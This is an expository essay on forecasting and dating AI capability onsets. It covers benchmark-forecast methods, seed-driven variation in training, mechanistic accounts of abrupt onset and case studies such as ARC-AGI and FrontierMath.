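A trend in a general index doesn't say when models will pass a particular test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. The direct route fits an S-curve from that input to the score:

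$$y = \sigma(ax + b).$$

The other routes go through a measure of general capability, $z$, in two steps:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f).$$

One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other is PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. The first step uses only frontier models because it aims to predict the best performance available. The second step uses every model, assuming that capability translates into benchmark scores in the same way for frontier models and the rest.

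For the back-test, the researchers took 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

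| Route | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from release date, then the benchmark score from PC-1. Few models in each group were on the frontier, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 may be noise. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

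The forecasts use the second-best method, which relies on Elo ratings, because private frontier models nearly always have one. Many of these models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1, and their training compute is usually secret.

### Checking the forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks of independent work, with both a low and a high forecast where they could. The low forecast assumes a simple harness, and the high one assumes the best published harness. The harness made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one.

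| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | High forecast's date for a strong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – | – |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human expert performance. The forecast reaches 1 around December 2026, but its 95% interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

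The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecast in a survey was slightly further off, at 88%. Faulty problems in the test may have contributed to both errors, because OpenAI's audit found enough of them to limit honest solutions to roughly 84%.

The forecast was more accurate about the onset date. It predicted that the record would reach 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In Kaliaperumal's list, the record passed 90% between April and July 2026, one to four months later than predicted, although the April and July scores came from different testers, which may have affected the date.

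Pimpale and colleagues had expected to underestimate progress because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era, but they overestimated it on this benchmark. Testing the low forecast of 54% would require running a frontier model from January 2026 in the original simple harness, so a leaderboard record isn't enough.

For the other two benchmarks, the evidence is about human forecasts rather than the statistical ones. Epoch AI found that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, partly because many expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that would draw scrutiny. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff expected faster progress on RE-Bench than occurred. These results show that forecasts for the same year can underestimate progress on one skill and overestimate it on another.

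A forecast also needs a rule for which scores count. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the survey accepted only scores from a single attempt per problem. It therefore excluded the 71.7% reported for o3 before its release, which was the best of five attempts. Including that score would have raised the record at the time from 70% to 71.7%.

### Fine-tuning weaker models to see ahead

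These forecasts need models that already score above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict an onset from models that still perform at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the capability appear in weaker models than prompting with a few examples does, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

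They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss, $L$, which is lower for stronger models. They described the score on a task as

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B,$$

which stays flat at $B$ until the loss falls below $E$ and then rises. $E$ is the onset. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, the onset follows what they call an emergence law,

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. For example, if the onset comes at a loss of 2.10 with 10,000 examples and 2.02 with 1,000, and $\alpha$ is 1, then each tenfold cut in data lowers the onset by 0.08. The curve then puts the onset for a prompt with five examples at a loss of about 1.84, and the researchers can predict this even if none of the weak models reaches that loss.

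They tested the law on snapshots saved during the training of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On every task, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest snapshots one by one to see how early the prediction would still have worked.

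| Task | Compute needed for onset, relative to the strongest model used in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, predicting performance at 1.9 times the compute gives about eight months' warning, and predicting it at 4.3 times gives about 19 months. Better training methods would shorten both periods. Snell and colleagues note that, for abilities that models already showed to some degree, OpenAI had predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in compute.

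The back-test had a large advantage over a real forecast because the researchers chose four tasks that they knew larger models could do. It therefore doesn't show how often the method would predict the onset of an ability that never appears. The researchers also don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already forming or speeds up its formation. This uncertainty matters less here than when researchers use fine-tuning to correct the dates of old models, because the fitted curve is meant to remove the effect of the extra training.

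Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three sizes, the researchers predicted that the ability to solve them would appear in a LLaMA 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion. This prediction remains untested because the largest released version has 70 billion parameters, and a direct test would need a larger one trained on the same data.

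Van Adrichem and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim with hinted scaling laws, which use hints instead of fine-tuning data and so don't require retraining the model. Both methods depend on stronger models being trained in the same way as weaker ones, so a new kind of training, such as the one behind o1-preview, could make the capability appear sooner than either method would predict.

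## What controlled training runs show about abrupt onset

Developers usually release one trained version of each model, so public scores can't show whether the same recipe would produce the same abilities again. The result depends partly on luck, because a random seed (the number that starts a computer's random-number generator) determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Researchers can isolate the effect of luck by training a model many times and changing only the seed.

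### Two clusters of scores

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer between 1 and 12, and trained each size with 200 seeds. Every run failed at the smallest sizes. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a low group and a high group.

The most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs first appeared. This ability therefore requires a minimum model size, but that minimum is smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeds.

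The random seed can determine what a model learns. In one grammar task, researchers trained models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fitted every training example: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Only the second is correct in English. The researchers tested 80 models of each size on sentences where the rules give different answers. Models with three layers scored about 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

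The researchers' most realistic test used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They reset the last layer of the half-billion-parameter version 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the chance level of 25%. The low group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split is better evidence that luck affects learning a format than that it affects learning facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above chance.

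### One run per size

Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per model size on a counting task and picked out two extreme series of runs. Scores for seed 93 jumped as model size increased, while those for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each series is in effect one random draw per size.

An invented example shows how this works. Runs that fail to acquire the ability score zero.

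| Model size | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run acquires the ability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Score of a run that acquires it | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Average score over many runs | 10 | 35 | 72 |

A researcher who trains one model per size has an 8% chance of seeing all three succeed, with scores of 50, 70 and 90, which looks like steady progress. There is a 32% chance of scores of 0, 0 and 90, which looks like a sudden jump. In 20% of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

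Suppose the three models are successive releases. The first success comes at the first release with probability 20%, at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and at the third with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32%. All three fail 8% of the time. If the releases are six months apart, luck alone can move the onset date by a year. More test questions won't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from training.

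A series of 0, 0 and 90 is also poor evidence for a fixed size threshold, below which every run fails and above which every run succeeds. If the threshold is equally likely to fall before the first model, between the first and second, between the second and third, or after the third, the chance of this series is 25%. With gradually rising odds of success, the chance is 32%, so the series hardly favours either explanation.

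Luck matters less for the frontier as a whole. If five developers each release a model with a 20% chance of having the ability, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one model has it. If none does, and each developer's next model has a 50% chance, at least one of those will almost certainly have it. Shared data or methods would make the outcomes less independent.

### Attention patterns

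Zhao and colleagues' results don't show what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. These weights are the head's attention pattern. A useful head may put nearly all its weight on one relevant token instead of spreading it evenly.

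A model that has read the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 can predict the next number using two attention heads. For each number, the first head records the number before it. The second head uses these records to find the earlier number that followed an 8, which is 9, and copies it. This method needs both heads, so learning only one of the two steps may barely improve the model's prediction.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether learning these patterns causes abrupt onset. The researchers used Pythia, a series of open models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Pythia's developers had saved 154 snapshots of every run. For each task, the researchers looked for the first snapshot in which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

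On the number-copying task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the point in training at which they learned it varied between seeds of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two snapshots. After the early part of training, snapshots were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. Because this probability is a continuous measure, pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump.

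To test the cause, the researchers took the last snapshot before the jump and gave it the same prompt. One head at a time, they replaced the head's attention pattern with its pattern from the next snapshot, without changing the model's weights, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once recovered most of the improvement, so the older snapshot could already do nearly everything else the task required.

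The result was similar on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. In one run, most of an attention head's weight shifted from "John" to "Mary" when the model began to answer correctly.

The experiment is good evidence that attention was the missing part, but it doesn't explain why one seed learned the pattern earlier than another. The main analysis also used only one prompt per task. Successful 410-million-parameter models reused many of the same heads across different prompts for the same copying task, but the prompts became solvable at different times. A benchmark with hundreds of prompts could therefore still improve gradually.

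Artificial tasks help explain why a model can train for a long time before its performance jumps. In one, the model receives 16 random bits and must predict whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If three bits matter, a model that has found only two of them still does no better than chance, so its predictions improve only when it finds the third. When eight bits mattered, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With an added bias that directed its attention to the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000.

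More attention heads also sped up learning on the artificial tasks, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. This may be why larger Pythia models succeeded earlier, but Baherwani and colleagues did not vary the number of heads in Pythia without changing anything else.

### Keeping what a rare example teaches

Finding a useful pattern is not enough if later training erases it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain the advantage of scale by how well models retain rare tasks. Their mathematical model gives each feature (a piece of information the network can represent) a usefulness of

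$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that come from task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the task's feature $j$ reduces the error on it. A network with room for $N$ features ends up with the $N$ most useful ones.

Suppose a common task supplies 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and each task's features have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying each value by the task's share of the examples gives the common task's first four features a usefulness of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature 0.08. A network with room for three features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but one with room for four would learn the rare task's best feature.

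Small networks learn from rare examples, but updates from common tasks overwrite that learning before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so updates from those tasks overwrite less, and what it learns from rare examples accumulates.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. In another test, they kept the total number of examples constant but delivered them in clumps, such as 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one per batch. Models learned less when the gaps between clumps were longer, as the retention account predicts.

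This account and the attention account can both be right, because a model has to find a pattern and then keep it. They differ on whether more training would help a small model that fails. If the difficulty is finding the pattern, a longer run may succeed, but if common tasks keep erasing it, more of the same data won't help. The Pythia runs that never learned to copy fit either explanation. Huang and colleagues call their account complementary to others, and suggest that adding examples of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. A developer could therefore make a capability appear earlier by changing only the data.

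### Stable averages

Luck has much less effect on broad benchmark scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was below one percentage point on most benchmarks. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025), who produced most of the Pythia runs, found only two outliers in average accuracy among 50 runs. But two runs of the same model size agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an agreement score of about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

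Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck in training, as it does for luck in testing. If each run had an independent 50% chance of learning to answer each of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the runs' total scores would be only about 1.6 percentage points.

Some studies find less stability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when they saw the data in the same order. By contrast, three 3-billion-parameter runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) that the predictions of larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, but that predictions of rare words still depended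 heavily on the seed.

The order in which models learn skills is also fairly consistent. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The average correlation between two models' learning orders was 0.81. Models usually learned the parts of a combined task before the whole, although the timing varied. If a release seems to pass a combined task before any model can do its parts, a researcher should check the test before accepting the date.

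### From small models to the frontier

The evidence for two clusters comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. GPT-3, from 2020, had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' study, and the abilities they tested were elementary. The ten 7-billion-parameter models can't show whether MMLU scores also form two clusters, because they were still at chance when their training ended after 210 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues saw a sudden rise in a 13-billion-parameter model at around 800 billion tokens, but they trained it only once, and another seed might have produced the rise earlier, later or not at all.

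Cost is the main obstacle to a direct test. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the original series, put the cost of training with 25 seeds at about $10 million, and frontier models cost far more to train. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper measure, the variation between the last few snapshots of a single run. This measure can show how much a score fluctuates, but not whether another run would have scored in the other cluster.

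Commercial models also go through further training, which can change when an ability appears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. Both then received the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one snapshot reached 8.5%, while the best from the other reached 55%. Their equal starting scores did not show how differently they would respond to this training.

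Luck can also affect this stage of training. Mao and colleagues started 16 runs from a snapshot that scored 13.5% and assigned rewards at random. Scores rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, but the best run reached 57%. Commercial developers don't normally reward answers at random, so their results may vary much less between runs. If a developer repeats this stage and releases only the best model, the public record omits the failed runs, which can make success look more reliable than it was.

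## What sharp jumps across model families suggest

Luck in training can explain why one model gains an ability that others in its family lack, but it's a poor explanation when several developers' models make the same gain within a few months. Results from other developers, later releases and related tasks can therefore help show what caused a jump. Researchers also need a way to compare the sizes of jumps across benchmarks, because a rise of 15 points may be routine on one and extraordinary on another.

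### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how early it arrives. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares each new record with the last one and with the earlier rate of progress:

$$\text{years early} = \frac{y_1-y_0}{r} - (t_1-t_0).$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the old and new records, $t_0$ and $t_1$ are their dates in years, and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. At that rate, reaching 800 would have taken 100 years, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early.

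AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years' results.

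How far ahead of its time a jump appears can depend heavily on which curve researchers extend. The SS Great Eastern, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that naval ships had been following.

### How early o1-preview was

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a good test case, because it coincides with a change in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview scored 135.8 twelve weeks later. Non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the calculation is

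$$\frac{135.77-130.00}{6} - 0.23 \approx 0.73 \text{ years},$$

or about nine months. The table shows how much that estimate depends on the inputs.

| Calculation | How early |
|---|---|
| Central scores and 6 points a year | 9 months |
| o1-preview at the low end of its 90% interval (132.2) | under 2 months |
| o1-preview at the high end of its interval (139.3) | 16 months |
| Distance above the fitted trend line, instead of above the last record | 6 months |
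| Rate of progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only (3 points a year) | 20 months |

Epoch's table has no interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because its score is one of the scale's fixed points. The last row matters because Epoch fitted its rate of 6 points a year to models released up to February 2025, so some of the data behind the "earlier" trend come from after the jump.

Every estimate is far below ten years, but that threshold is almost meaningless for such a young trend. To be ten years early, o1-preview would have had to score about 61 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the index rose only 36 points in the 39 months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. AI Impacts designed its thresholds for technologies with long histories. A gain that arrives nine months early can still matter a great deal to a developer that releases a new model every few months.

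Measuring a single jump can also miss a lasting change of pace. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that a new class of superconductors raised the record temperature for superconductivity in 1987 by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace concludes that a new technology may change the rate of progress more than it causes a one-off jump. Reasoning models fit that description, since their index scores rose by 14 points a year.

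### Explanations and what they predict

A jump can come from a new training method, more computing power, data chosen for the task, a changed harness or luck. Each explanation predicts different results for other models and tasks.

| Explanation | Other developers' models | Later models from the same developer | Related tasks nobody targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | Gain once rivals adopt the method | Keep the gain | Improve where the method applies |
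| More compute | Gain once rivals spend as much | Keep the gain | Improve broadly |
| Targeted data | Gain only if rivals target the task too | May lose the gain | Improve little |
| Changed harness | Gain in the same harness, even if they are older | Keep the gain while the harness stays | Improve if they need the same features |
| Luck | Have no reason to gain | Often lose the gain | Improve little |

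These predictions overlap. If a benchmark is famous, every developer may train for it, and targeted data will then spread between companies as a new method would. Developers also have little reason to discard data that worked. Performance on related tasks is therefore the most informative of the three tests, although outsiders seldom know which tasks a developer targeted.

These explanations can also combine with a hidden threshold. Grace's example is the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. A model family might similarly improve at planning and memory for several releases before one of its models can finish a task that needs both.

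The reasoning-model jump passes the first two tests. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and scored 139.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February and scored 141.8. Scores for OpenAI's later models kept rising, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

DeepSeek's results also help separate the effect of the training method from that of pre-training compute. R1 uses the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days earlier, but scored 6.6 points higher. Google's first result was weaker, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scoring only one point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from December. The index covers many benchmarks, so the gain was fairly broad, though most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics and programming.

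### ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. The best models scored about 3.0% in May 2025, and one scored 84.6% in February 2026. On those two scores alone, the ability seems to have appeared from almost nothing in nine months.

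| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best early result | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February version) | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 95.8% |

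When the intermediate releases are included, the jump becomes a steep climb. Between late November and mid-February, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each raised the previous score in the table by 15 to 17 points. From May 2025 to 5 February 2026, scores rose by about a quarter of a point per day. Deep Think's 84.6% came about eight weeks earlier than expected at that rate.

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which had two attempts at each puzzle. Most of the other scores up to April come from *ARC-AGI-2*, by There's AI For That, which marks them as self-reported. *ARC-AGI-2* also lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 45.1% on 12 February 2026, while IntuitionLabs gives 84.6% for the February version. The lower score probably belongs to an earlier version, because a preview of Deep Think was already available in December. A researcher who used the lower score would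 miss the biggest result of that month.

Extra software can raise a score as much as a new model does. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the start-up Poetiq that scored 75% using GPT-5.2, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone. Poetiq said that GPT-5.2 had no special training for this. The 75% did not come from the official semi-private puzzles, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, and one observer doubted that the approach would transfer to other problems. IntuitionLabs lists a system from Imbue that scored 95.1% with Gemini 3.1, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If a list of record scores included such systems along with models, it would date the models' first 90% score months too early.

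Luck cannot explain gains that three developers made within three months and then extended. A new method or targeted training could explain them, so testing related tasks matters more. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 are a demanding related task, since they also require a solver to infer unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the puzzles and 0.43% on the games.

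That contrast is evidence against a general ability to learn new rules, but it doesn't prove that developers trained narrowly for the puzzles. Low scores on the games could also reflect their demands on exploration and long-term memory, or the official harness, which discarded some models' reasoning between moves. But the gap has persisted in smaller models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October.

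### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize later revised Opus 4.6's score to 0.50%, which put it in first place, but differences between scores this close to zero mean little.

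The best score in the Standard harness stayed below 1% through the spring. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the harness with OpenAI's memory features.

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities. The July results make the step look smaller. If the record had kept rising at its average pace between launch and Opus 5, it would have reached 62.7% about three months later than it did. Opus 5 was further ahead of its own trend, by about ten months, because the record was so low until July.

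If nobody had tested Sol or Opus 5, the AI Impacts formula would have given no usable answer. The record score did not rise between March and May, so the rate of progress was zero and any later gain would have counted as infinitely early. In such cases, AI Impacts checks whether the earlier trend was clear enough to extend, and a few scores below 1% on a new test don't show a clear enough trend.

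Part of the jump from Opus 5 to Astra comes from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its High setting, but Astra's 62.7% comes from its maximum setting. At High, Astra scored 54.8%, which cuts the gap from 33 points to 25, though the two companies' High settings may not be equivalent. Strangely, Astra's Standard score was also lower at low reasoning (17.5%) than with reasoning turned off (35.2%). If ARC Prize had tested only the low setting, Astra would have appeared worse than Opus 5.

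How models succeed on the games is some evidence of a real threshold. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on whether a model finishes a level and how few actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. Before the launch, it had expected them to need many more actions than people even when they could solve a game. If a model nearly understands a game, a slight improvement may therefore raise its score from close to zero to a good one.

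Two families also developed similar techniques. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation, which researchers had not seen before in these tests. Astra later used its own compact notation to record objects, rules and plans. Better general reasoning, or similar training at both companies, would explain this similarity better than a lucky run would.

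The gain soon appeared at other companies. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The table doesn't list the harness used for each result. If these models used their developers' own memory features, they should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. In that case, rivals caught up in the autumn but the record barely rose.

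Argon's score came 40 days after Astra's. That is very little time for a rival to learn a new training method and build a frontier model with it, so Google was probably already working along similar lines. Such a fast spread suggests that several developers were approaching the same threshold independently, but it could also have come from a new testing condition that became available to all of them at once.

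Evidence from related tasks is weaker. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-style computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. The odds of success rose about 1.4-fold, compared with about 20-fold on the Standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which uses puzzle games. Astra also took about 47% less time per task in OpenAI's latency simulations, so the score understates the improvement, but the gain was still much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside researchers' warnings that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection applies less to the 62.7% from the Standard harness.

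### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% that September. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* calls Astra's score "genuinely striking".

At the average pace from July 2025 to May 2026, a score of 97.6% would have come seven or eight months later than it did. But the three scores don't all come from the same version of the test. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

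Faulty problems could have held down the earlier scores. In the extreme case where correct answers were marked wrong on 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, a system could have scored at most 58% by answering correctly. The co-mathematician's 48% would then mean it solved about 83% of the sound problems, and the rise to 97.6% would be about 15 points instead of 50. The true effect is probably smaller, because the 42% covers every tier and some errors would not have caused correct answers to fail. Re-running the older systems on the corrected problems would show how large the jump was.

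The set-ups also differ, because the co-mathematician is a system built around models and Astra is a model that OpenAI released. The co-mathematician's 48% is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary models could do in May. With a criterion of 50%, the scores date the onset to September 2026, but a released model might have passed earlier on the corrected problems.

### An ability that later models lacked

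In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. When users gave it the written record of a chess game, it continued with sensible moves and rarely broke the rules. In tests, it played at around 1,750 Elo, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models of the time, including the more capable GPT-4, played worse. A year later, many newer chat models still lost badly to a chess program on an easy setting.

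This jump failed the persistence test. Targeted data is probably part of the explanation, since OpenAI researchers have said that GPT-4's training data included recorded games between players rated 1,800 or higher. But GPT-4 had that data and still played worse in conversation, so the format or the chat training must also have mattered. Experiments with GPT-4o support this, since it played much better when testers gave it a few examples and had it write out the whole game so far before choosing a move.

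Chat models have since recovered at least some of this ability. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament between eight general-purpose models on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, beating Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. The tournament did not produce a rating comparable with the earlier 1,750, so it does not show when chat models overtook GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Specialised chess programs remain far stronger, and their progress was much steadier. AI Impacts found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

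If the criterion is a rating of 1,700 Elo, language models could first play chess in September 2023. That date is correct even though many later models would have failed the same test. Because the running maximum never falls, it can't show that newer models have lost an ability, so finding out what current models can do requires testing them.

### Do incentives make progress look smooth?

Published records may also improve more smoothly than the underlying research. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. His example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on the ImageNet benchmark only from 4.94% to 4.82%, although removing the technique from later image-recognition models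 would have hurt their performance badly.

If Greenblatt is right, a large advance can look small when it is first published, with the rest of its gains appearing in later papers. A researcher dating a capability from published scores would then place it too late and credit the wrong release. Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmark curves are weak evidence that progress will stay smooth when investment is much higher and researchers' incentives are different.

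Commenters on the essay disagree about how much follows from it. One says that error rates on ImageNet were already so low that further improvements meant little, partly because some of the labels were wrong, and that the real progress had moved to other tasks. Another expects many people to keep working hard for tiny improvements right up to very advanced AI, so the same incentives that smoothed past progress should smooth future progress too. This commenter adds that early inventions in a field tend to bring bigger jumps than later ones, so the size of future jumps depends partly on how mature AI already is. A third agrees that incentives add points to the curve but doubts that they rule out a jump just before human-level AI.

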